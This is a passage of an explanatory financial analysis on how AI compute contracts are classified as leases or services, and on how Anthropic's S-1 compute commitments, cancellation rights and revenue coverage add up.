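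A reserved cluster is much harder to classify, and two careful accountants could easily disagree about it. A three-year contract for 10,000 GPUs might list each server and the hall where it stands, and give the developer sole use of the servers and control over what to train. The only real doubt is then whether the supplier has a substantive right to substitute other machines. The contract may well let the supplier move the developer to equivalent ones. But GPUs that train a model together need very fast connections between them, so the supplier would have to find another cluster of the same size, copy the data and interrupt the work. If this would cost the supplier more than it could gain, the right is not substantive and the contract is a lease. If the supplier has many identical clusters and can switch between them cheaply, the contract might be a service. Deleting the serial numbers from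 the contract would not settle which it is, because the supplier would still need other machines to offer.

In the last arrangement, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If nobody else uses the chips and Anthropic decides what they run, this is a lease, regardless of who operates the building. There may be a second lease for the building, which can also be an identified asset. Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment run for five years, and some of its power and facility contracts run for 20.

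### Finance leases and operating leases

Once a US company has concluded that it has a lease, it must decide which kind. A finance lease resembles buying the asset with borrowed money, and an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these conditions when it begins:

- Ownership passes to the tenant by the end of the lease.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
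- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
- The present value of the payments, plus any residual value that the tenant guarantees, amounts to substantially all of the asset's fair value.
- The asset is so specialised that its owner will have no other use for it afterwards.

Companies often read "major part" as 75% and "substantially all" as 90%. CoreWeave uses both thresholds for the assets it rents from others, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

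Whether a lease is a finance lease or an operating lease can depend on how long the company thinks chips last. A five-year lease of new chips covers 83% of a six-year life, so it is a finance lease. It covers only 71% of a seven-year life, so it could be an operating lease if it meets none of the other conditions for a finance lease. Strictly, the test uses the asset's economic life to any user, which may be longer than its useful life to one company. Buildings usually last much longer than their leases. For example, a 20-year lease covers only half of a building's 40-year life.

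Most other countries use the international standard, IFRS 16, and foreign companies that list in the United States may use it too. Its definition of a lease is almost the same as the US one, so the reserved cluster raises the same difficulty. The two standards differ mainly in how a tenant accounts for a contract once it counts as a lease. Under IFRS 16, a tenant accounts for almost all its leases as if they were US finance leases. It can leave out leases of low-value assets, but that exemption is meant for items worth about $5,000 or less when new, such as laptops, and an AI server costs far more.

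### A $2 billion contract under each treatment

An invented developer has revenue of $5 billion a year and running costs of $2 billion before paying for compute. It signs a five-year compute contract at $2 billion a year, payable at each year's end, and it would pay 8% to borrow. If the contract is a service, the developer records no liability on the first day. If it is a lease, the developer records the present value of the five payments:

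2 × (1 − 1.08^−5) / 0.08 ≈ $7.99 billion

| First year ($ billion) | Service | Operating lease | Finance lease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability on the first day | 0 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| Amount usually counted as debt | 0 | 0 | 7.99 |
| Expense from the contract | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Operating profit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Profit before depreciation and interest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Profit before tax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
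| Effect on operating cash flow | −2.00 | −2.00 | −0.64 |

Under a finance lease, the developer expenses the $7.99 billion asset evenly over five years, at $1.60 billion a year, and pays interest on the liability. The interest is $0.64 billion in the first year and shrinks as the developer pays the liability down, so the total expense falls from $2.24 billion in the first year to $1.75 billion in the last. Every column adds up to $10 billion over the contract.

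Profit before depreciation and interest is three times as high under the finance lease, although the developer pays the same cash. Investors often use this measure (EBITDA, which also leaves out tax) to compare companies with a lot of equipment. It would be very misleading here, because it excludes the whole cost of compute. The finance lease also improves operating cash flow, because the developer reports $1.36 billion of the first payment, the part that reduces the lease liability, as a financing cash flow.

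An operating lease appears on the balance sheet as a lease, but its expense is reported in the income statement like that of a service. US accounting rules treat its liability as an operating one, so companies usually leave it out when they state their debt. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported about $21.4 billion of debt and, on separate lines, $8.2 billion of operating lease liabilities, which were more than a quarter of the combined total. Under IFRS 16, the tenant's accounts would look like the finance-lease column whether US rules classified the lease as operating or finance.

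The liability also depends on the tenant's credit. When a tenant cannot work out the interest rate built into the lease, it uses the rate at which it could borrow against similar security, so a weaker borrower appears to owe less. A developer that had to pay 12% would record only $7.21 billion for the same payments.

### When the liability appears and what it leaves out

Like Larch with its data hall, a tenant records no liability until the asset is ready, because until then it has nothing to use and the supplier may never finish. (There is an exception for a tenant that controls the asset during construction, for example because it can buy the half-finished building at any time. It has to record the construction as its own.)

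AI companies have very large lease commitments that they have not yet recorded. As of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. Fortune (2026) put the total for Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet at $662 billion, and at one of those companies the figure rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in one quarter. As of November 2025, CoreWeave had $34 billion of payments due as a tenant on leases that had not begun, according to Fortune (2025).

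Even after the lease begins, the liability can be much smaller than the amount the tenant expects to pay, because it excludes variable payments that depend on use or on the supplier's costs. CoreWeave treats its share of maintenance, utilities and physical security at some data centres as variable, and records the expense as it arises. If $0.8 billion of the $2 billion yearly payment depended on use, the opening liability would fall to $4.79 billion. But a minimum payment counts as fixed, so under a take-or-pay contract the liability includes at least that minimum. Global Data Center Hub reported that some of Anthropic's 20-year power and data-centre contracts pass on fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic could hardly avoid those costs while running a gas-powered data centre, but in a lease they would still be excluded from the liability.

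Renewal options have a similar effect. A tenant counts the extra years only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which is a strict test. If the developer signed for two years with an option to extend for three more, it could start with a liability of $3.57 billion instead of $7.99 billion. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI hardware has a much shorter useful life, so tenants have good reason to prefer short leases with options. Meta has an initial lease commitment of about $12.31 billion on a campus that will cost roughly $27 billion to develop, according to extracts from its filings collected by Hudson Labs. It has also guaranteed the value of the property up to a threshold of about $28 billion that declines over time, which could make leaving expensive. Meta would include in its lease liability only the amount it will probably have to pay under that guarantee.

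A company that leases an asset can also choose to keep the lease off its balance sheet, whatever the amount, if the term is 12 months or less and the company is not reasonably certain to buy the asset. Either side could end SpaceX's May 2026 agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which made the binding term much shorter than 12 months. Anthropic could therefore have kept payments of $1.25 billion a month off its balance sheet even if the agreements were leases. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 put its short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter. The accounting result is much the same whether or not any of that compute is leased.

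A contract for chips often includes staff, repairs and other services. A tenant may separate these from the lease or, as CoreWeave does, treat everything as one lease, which can make the liability larger. If $0.3 billion of the $2 billion paid for services at a fixed price, a developer that separated them would record a liability of $6.79 billion, $1.2 billion less than one that did not.

### CoreWeave's contracts as services

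The supplier and the customer apply the same definition of a lease, but each makes its own judgment. ASC 842 does not require them to reach the same answer.

CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from committed contracts, which generally run for one to six years and are typically take-or-pay. It treats them as services on the grounds that "generally" either there are no identified assets or the customers do not control or direct the use of the hardware. CoreWeave does not say which reason applies to which contracts, and outsiders cannot tell without reading them. CoreWeave may often be able to swap one server for another, which would support the first reason. The second is harder to accept when a developer has a large cluster to itself and decides everything it runs for several years.

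Deloitte named this judgment a critical audit matter in its March 2026 report, a year after the IPO. To test CoreWeave's conclusion, Deloitte read a sample of the contracts and order forms and checked how managers had identified and treated the terms. It then gave the accounts a clean opinion, so naming a critical audit matter did not mean it disagreed with the managers.

By treating its contracts as services, CoreWeave keeps the chips on its balance sheet, depreciates them over six years, and spreads the revenue evenly over the contract. Its accounts would be almost the same if the contracts were operating leases. They would change substantially if the contracts were leases that met one of the conditions for a finance lease, as a five-year lease of new chips with a six-year life would. The supplier classifies such a lease as a sales-type lease, so CoreWeave would have to remove the chips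 from its balance sheet and record the money due from the customer instead.

Suppose a supplier pays $7 billion for the chips behind the $2 billion contract and they are worthless after five years. Leaving out power and staff, a supplier that treats the contract as a service reports $2 billion of revenue, $1.4 billion of depreciation and $0.6 billion of profit each year. If it treats the contract as a sales-type lease, presented as a way of financing the customer, it reports only interest on the $7 billion. At the 13.2% return built into these payments, the interest is about $0.92 billion in the first year and $0.23 billion in the last. Total profit is $3 billion either way. The service treatment makes CoreWeave look larger, because it reports more revenue, but delays some of the profit.

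Treating the contracts as services means that CoreWeave has depreciation to report, but it does not determine where the depreciation goes. CoreWeave puts the depreciation of its servers and networking equipment under "technology and infrastructure", separately from "cost of revenue". This raises its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of earning it. Cape Fear Advisors argued in *CoreWeave, Adding It Up* that the service treatment also inflates gross margin, but CoreWeave could have put the depreciation in cost of revenue and still called the contracts services.

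That placement raises the gross margin calculated from CoreWeave's accounts. The income statement has no line for gross profit, but subtracting the $1.45 billion cost of revenue from 2025 revenue of $5.13 billion gives a gross margin of 72%. Technology and infrastructure included about $2.3 billion of depreciation and amortisation, mostly on equipment that customers were paying to use. Moving all of it into cost of revenue would reduce the margin to about 27% and leave the operating loss unchanged at $46 million.

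Gross margins are therefore a poor way to compare CoreWeave with a cloud company that puts server depreciation in cost of revenue. A new rule will make it easier to adjust for this difference. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, public companies will have to show in their notes how much depreciation each main expense line contains.

Cape Fear Advisors also connected the service treatment to CoreWeave's borrowing, because CoreWeave pledges to lenders the chips and contracts that stay on its books. That link is weaker than it sounds, because removing a chip from the balance sheet does not transfer legal ownership, so CoreWeave could still pledge chips it had leased out.

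### Whether the boundary is in the right place

There is a good case for the present rule. A cloud supplier has to deliver its service every day, and if it stops, the customer can normally stop paying or claim a credit. A tenant, by contrast, already controls the machines. If every binding promise to pay created a liability, companies would also have to record long contracts for electricity, shipping and raw materials, along with assets that they do not control. The balance sheet would be larger, but investors would find it harder to tell what the company has. Companies can disclose these promises in the notes instead.

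One objection to the rule is that a developer with a five-year take-or-pay contract has promised the same $10 billion whether the contract is a lease or a service, so a lender who wants to know if the developer can pay its bills has little reason to care who could swap the servers. The rule also gives companies a reason to write contracts that avoid lease treatment, for instance by giving the supplier wider rights to substitute servers, when the change makes little difference to the customer.

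Companies account for similar data-centre arrangements differently. PayPal includes data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block reports the cost of similar third-party facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026). Their contracts may differ in ways that outsiders can't see. Even within CoreWeave, some agreements for space in other companies' data centres are leases on the balance sheet, while others do not meet the definition of a lease and go straight into cost of revenue. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that the figures can be too low even for contracts that companies report as leases, because they follow the accounting definition of an obligation.

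Control of the machines is a reasonable test of who has an asset, but investors can learn little from it about how much a company has promised to pay. Moving the line between leases and services would probably just create new borderline contracts. A better remedy would be to bring back something like the table of contractual obligations that the SEC abolished in 2020, with yearly payments for every large compute contract. Investors could then discount the payments and compare a service with a lease themselves.

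## Adding up what a company has committed to pay for compute

Since the SEC no longer requires that table, investors have to assemble one themselves from different parts of the prospectus, and it is easy to get wrong. After Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026, readers of the same document arrived at totals between $475 billion and about $800 billion. They were adding up different things, though their arithmetic was mostly correct.

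### How to count

The first step is to sort the company's obligations and plans into groups, because companies report them in different places and some are much firmer than others.

| Type of spending | Where to look | How to treat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded liabilities, such as loans and leases that have begun | Balance sheet and debt and lease notes | Count the payments still to come |
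| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | Note on commitments | Count the minimum |
| Leases not yet commenced | Lease note | Count, but show separately, since the landlord may never deliver |
| Agreements signed after the balance-sheet date | Note on subsequent events | Count only what they add to earlier contracts |
| Estimates of later purchases | Management's discussion | Show beside the total |
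| Announced plans that bind no one | Press releases and interviews | Leave out |

The next step is to remove any commitment that appears twice. Suppose a note in Larch's accounts for December lists its $200 million cloud contract, and in February, before publishing the accounts, Larch raises the contract to $260 million. If the note on subsequent events gives the contract's new value, a reader who adds the two notes gets $460 million, but Larch has promised only $260 million.

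The remaining amounts should go into columns by due date, with separate rows for contracts the company can cancel and those it can't. For a contract it can cancel, the firm amount is what the company would pay if it gave notice at the first opportunity, including any exit fee. The company may well spend the rest too, but it isn't obliged to.

### What the notes have to include

ASC 440, the US accounting standard for purchase commitments, covers unconditional purchase obligations, which are promises to pay fixed or minimum amounts for future goods or services. The usual example is a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

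The standard's detailed requirements apply only to long, non-cancellable contracts that helped the supplier finance its facilities. A contract still counts as non-cancellable if the buyer can cancel only in a remote event, with the supplier's permission, or by paying a penalty so large that the buyer will almost certainly stay.

For these obligations, the company must describe the nature and length of the contract and any variable payments. It must give the fixed amount in total and, where it can work them out, the amounts for each of the next five years. It must also state how much it bought under the contract in each period its income statements cover. The standard encourages but doesn't require companies to disclose the present value of the payments.

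Some compute contracts last longer than the five years covered by the yearly figures. If a contract lasts 20 years, a reader can find the amount due in the last 15 only by subtracting the yearly figures from the total. The result doesn't show whether the company pays evenly over those 15 years or owes most of the money in year six.

Leases come under ASC 842, which requires a company to describe significant leases that have not begun but does not require a payment schedule for them. Under another standard, if leaving out an agreement signed after the balance-sheet date would make the accounts misleading, the company must describe it and estimate its financial effect if it can. A company can therefore follow every rule and still report its compute commitments in three separate notes, with different dates and a yearly payment schedule in only one of them.

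### Anthropic's total

Anthropic's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 shows $482 million of capital spending, all of it on property and equipment. At the end of June, according to Global Data Center Hub, the company also had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet commenced. Six months earlier, those figures were $54.6 billion and $50.2 billion, so the total rose from $104.8 billion to $587.0 billion.

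New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations, bringing the sum to $832 billion. This figure is rough because the measures in the filing overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic also estimated that it would buy $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but did not include this estimate in its commitments table. It left its own total blank in the October filing.

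Anthropic filled in the blank a week later. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. The amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

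The company's own total is higher than $832 billion, even though it presumably excludes the overlaps. It starts from 30 September instead of 30 June and includes agreements signed in October, so it probably covers contracts that the earlier figures missed. Adding the estimate for Google's chips would bring the total to more than $1 trillion, but the company does not yet owe the estimated amount.

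The total also depends on the version of the filing. It rose by $5.5 billion in eight days, and Anthropic then filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and a final prospectus, which capefearadvisors dates to 19 November. The final prospectus is the best source for quoting a total.

### Why the published totals differed

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the lowest of the October totals, at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The $389.9 billion figure can be reached only by adding the minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, $269.4 billion, to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can cancel most of it. The total therefore includes both money that Anthropic must pay and money that it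 may decide not to spend.

Kahn also gave a figure of as much as $750 billion, including chip leases. One way to reach it is to add $125.2 billion of rent on five-year leases and the top of the estimate for Google's chips. If Kahn calculated it this way, the figure includes up to $150 billion that Anthropic had not yet committed to spend.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gets its total of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips to $417 billion in agreements. Anthropic can't have signed those agreements on 31 December 2025, as Forlini wrote, because its purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only $104.8 billion on that date. It probably signed them in the months that followed and described them in a note to its 2025 accounts. If so, many of them are already in the June figures,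 and adding the $417 billion to those figures would count them twice.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates the total at roughly $800 billion. This was the best of the October estimates and is close to the $832 billion obtained by adding purchase commitments, leases that have not yet started and later agreements.

An even earlier figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, which is based on a Reuters report. Ten years doesn't cover all of a 20-year contract, and Anthropic signed or enlarged several agreements after the draft.

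The Google contract is easy to count twice. Rijo reports that its minimum was $114.5 billion in the first public filing and $121.3 billion a week later. An amendment added the $6.8 billion difference, but a reader who treated the two figures as separate contracts would have counted $235.8 billion.

### Due dates and present value

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, EconoTimes reports. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, the payments fall into three periods: those 12 months, the remaining time to the end of 2030, and 2031 to 2045.

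| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) | Present value at 8% ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117.2 | 312.0 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30.0 | 192.2 |
| **Total** | **900.9** | | **572.2** |

Anthropic's committed payments are highest from 2028 to 2030, when they average about two-thirds more than in the first year. After that the average drops to about $30 billion, though the company will probably have signed other contracts by then.

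The yearly schedule in the notes left out leases that had not begun and agreements signed after September 2026, so it showed much less than the full amount due. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the schedule in the 2 November amendment listed $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. If payments are even through 2027, about $27 billion of that falls in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the full amount due in that year at $69.8 billion.

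The last column of the table discounts the payments to September 2026 at an illustrative rate of 8%, assuming that Anthropic pays evenly within each period. At 5% the total would be about $663 billion, and at 12% about $485 billion.

Discounting makes the most difference to long contracts. A company that pays $20 billion evenly over five years, at the end of each year, has promised $16.0 billion in present value at 8%. If it spreads the same $20 billion over 20 years, the present value is only $9.8 billion:

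1 × (1 − 1.08^−20) / 0.08 ≈ $9.8 billion

For Anthropic, payments due after 2030 make up half of the $900.9 billion but only a third of that sum's present value. Present values are therefore better for comparing Anthropic's total with that of a company whose contracts last five years. They are much less useful for judging whether Anthropic will have enough cash in 2029, because its suppliers will bill it for the full amount.

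### Which payments Anthropic can avoid

Sean gives the minimums and cancellation rights for the three large cloud contracts. The SpaceX terms are from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Anthropic's way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
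| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic can use less capacity under the Google and Amazon contracts, but it must still pay at least the minimum in each. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion total.

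Microsoft's contract is a little looser. If Microsoft is late with a block of capacity, Anthropic can cancel that block and owe nothing for it, but it would then have to find the computing power somewhere else.

Other contracts depend on events outside Anthropic's control. In the 2 November amendment, Cape Fear Advisors found $213.8 billion of arrangements that were subject to a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or to termination rights. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by the end of September 2027. If the $895.4 billion includes the whole $213.8 billion, about $681.6 billion has no such conditions.

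The conditional part still binds Anthropic. A supplier that gets its financing and builds the data centre can hold Anthropic to the contract, even if Anthropic no longer wants the space. The condition matters most when lenders become cautious, because Anthropic could then lose both the future capacity and the obligation to pay for it.

### The SpaceX agreements

The SpaceX contract shows how much a contract's headline value can differ from what the customer must pay. At $1.25 billion a month, the June terms had a headline value of about $45 billion. The real figure would have been slightly lower because, according to the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it brought the capacity online.

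Neither side could give notice in the first three months, so when Anthropic signed, it was committed to about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion. After those three months, its commitment would have fallen to the $3.75 billion due over the notice period. It would have stayed at that level almost to the end of the contract, because each month without notice makes the earliest possible exit a month later.

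The companies enlarged the deal before that could happen. It was listed at up to $84.5 billion in the confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, 龙 reports, and at up to $120.5 billion in the public filing in October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. Its filing of 10 November gave the same terms, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

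Anthropic and SpaceX now have two agreements, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that either company could be out of one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The firmly committed amount depends on how the $3.1 billion a month is split between the agreements. From the start of December 2026, it is about $12.4 billion if nearly all the money is in the agreement that can end first, and about $18.6 billion if nearly all is in the other. In both cases, most of the $120.5 billion is optional.

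The $389.9 billion that Kahn reported for the four large cloud suppliers falls below $300 billion if the firm amount replaces the maximum. Subtracting the $213.8 billion of conditional arrangements probably does not make this correction, because the SpaceX agreements would cost about $12.4 billion from June to September 2027 alone, far more than the $4.3 billion of conditional payments that Anthropic expected by then.

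In describing the arrangement, Anthropic names SpaceX and gives the maximum, the monthly rate and the notice terms. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus. Its third-quarter report says that its cloud contracts in general are "typically three years" and that either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX also reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in that quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified this customer as Anthropic. That share was about $5.03 billion. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the same three months, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that compute.

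SpaceX has good reason not to present the $120.5 billion as contracted revenue. Under US revenue rules, a contract that either side can end without a substantial penalty counts only until the earliest date it could end. SpaceX's remaining performance obligations should therefore exclude the months after that date, even if both companies expect to continue.

Anthropic said in the 2 November amendment that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, as Rijo reports. Short contracts give a company flexibility and make its commitments look smaller, but they can increase its current expenses.

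### Power contracts that outlast the chips

The payments in Anthropic's 20-year contracts for power and data centres rise every year, according to Global Data Center Hub. Several of the planned sites will rely on their own gas-fired generators. A company that builds a gas plant for a single data centre needs a customer for decades, because it may have no other buyer for the power.

Annual price increases add up over a long contract. A contract that starts at $1 billion a year costs $20 billion over 20 years if the price stays the same, but $26.9 billion if it rises by 3% a year (a hypothetical rate). A reader who multiplies the first year's payment by 20 would miss more than a quarter of the cost in the second case.

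Fuel is harder to count because, without a cap on what Anthropic pays for gas, there is no fixed amount to put in a table. A company can at best disclose how much fuel it expects to use and how a given change in the gas price would affect its costs. Without that information, a reader can only assume that the reported total is too low for these sites.

Anthropic has made other electricity commitments that are hard to include in a total. It guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre landlord's contract to buy electricity, and would have to pay only if the landlord did not. It has also publicly promised to cover any increases its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices. That promise has no stated limit, and nobody can know its cost until regulators or the company decide how to measure the increases.

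The $900.9 billion also excludes the cost of replacing chips over the course of these long contracts. With five-year equipment leases, Anthropic will probably need three more sets of chips to keep using a site for 20 years, and it has not yet committed to buy or lease them. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). This lets Anthropic choose newer chips later.

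### OpenAI's announced plans

OpenAI's best-known spending figures are not comparable with Anthropic's. In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at "commitments" of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, but that figure appears to have included deals still under negotiation as well as signed contracts.

Some of the contracts were binding. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of its cloud services. Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI was much less firm. The two companies announced a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion. Two months later, Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement.

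In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had given investors a lower figure, a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. OpenAI probably expects to spend more in the later years, so even these averages exaggerate the change.

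A company needs its supplier's agreement to lower a take-or-pay minimum, but not to lower a spending target. If OpenAI's plans really shrank, at least part of the $1.4 trillion was probably never binding. The $600 billion is also a target, and OpenAI may have signed contracts for more or less than that. It covers plans through 2030, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which covers signed contracts through 2045.

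## Testing whether revenue can cover the commitments

Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and its customers have committed to spend only a small part of that amount. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the contract payments, which don't include staff pay.

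Anthropic has far more cash than it needs to fill this gap, and its revenue is still growing quickly. But the payments get much larger from late 2027, and whether the company can meet them depends mostly on sales it hasn't made yet.

### Revenue that customers can withdraw

Kahn reports that business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

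At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations. This figure includes amounts that customers cannot cancel and deferred revenue, which is money Anthropic has received or billed for services it has yet to deliver, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). It equals less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about 15% of the payments due in the year to September 2027. Some of it may already be in Anthropic's bank account, so adding the full $10.8 billion to the company's cash could count that money twice.

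A customer that pays by the token adds nothing to the backlog, however much it spends, so a small backlog doesn't mean that customers are about to leave. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of approximately 900% in September, according to Rijo. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier, so those customers were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. These figures are very strong, but customers that haven't signed long contracts can also cut their spending quickly.

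Anthropic depends less on any single customer than CoreWeave does on Microsoft. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted article on the filing, puts the top five customers at about 25% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, with none above 10%. It also reports that 48% of first-half revenue came through marketplaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft distribute Claude as well as competing with it, so Anthropic relies on the same companies for compute and for some of its sales.

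Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. These contracts make its revenue safer but reduce what it earns per token. For now, it relies on growth. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," it wrote in its S-1, to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

### How compute divides between customers and research

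Anthropic uses compute both to run its models for customers and to develop new ones. The cost of serving customers goes into cost of revenue, while the cost of developing models goes into research and development. Gross margin reflects only the cost of revenue. The same chips can serve customers at some hours and develop models at others, so a developer has to divide their cost between the two categories, and outside readers cannot check the division.

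Press reports disagree about how much Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research, which would total $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the total for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's S-1 is $8.945 billion.

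The company's total for compute is the figure to use. The $9.7 billion exceeds that total, so it can't all be compute. It is probably the whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay. This is consistent with revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Subtracting the $9.7 billion and the $2.4 billion cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else. If the whole cost of revenue was compute, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for other purposes, presumably mostly research.

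Anthropic's gross margin was 85% after subtracting $2.4 billion in cost of revenue, up from about 12% a year earlier. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treats this margin as an answer to the company's doubters. But subtracting all compute spending leaves 45% of revenue. Moving $1 billion of compute from research to cost of revenue would lower the gross margin by about six percentage points without changing the operating loss.

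The 45% figure is the better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers, because they charge for the chips whatever Anthropic runs on them. There is a reasonable argument for the 85% figure, since Anthropic could stop training and be extremely profitable for a while by selling the models it has. But customers move to better models within months, so a developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell.

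Gross margin could be particularly misleading in a downturn. If customers left and Anthropic gave the spare chips to its researchers, the cost of those chips would move from cost of revenue to research expense. The company could still report a gross margin near 85% while its total loss grew.

### Profit, adjusted profit and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, then by 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

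The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which excludes those donation charges and share-based pay. Accounting standards do not define this measure, so other companies may exclude different items. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, when its adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion. That profit is about $3.1 billion higher than the $567 million loss. The donation charges account for $2.0 billion of the difference, and share-based pay presumably accounts for the other $1.1 billion.

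Leaving out the cost of paying employees in shares makes sense when judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, because that cost uses no cash. It makes less sense when valuing the shares, because issuing shares to employees leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Adjusted profit is calculated after subtracting compute costs, but it may soon leave some of them out. If Anthropic's five-year chip leases are finance leases, part of their cost will be recorded as interest once they begin, and operating profit excludes interest.

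The net loss is much less useful here. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of expense came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. If an investor lends $1 billion through a note that now converts into shares worth $3 billion, the company may have to record the extra $2 billion as an expense, even though it doesn't pay that money to anyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces a further $8.8 billion to fair-value accounting on agreements to issue notes.

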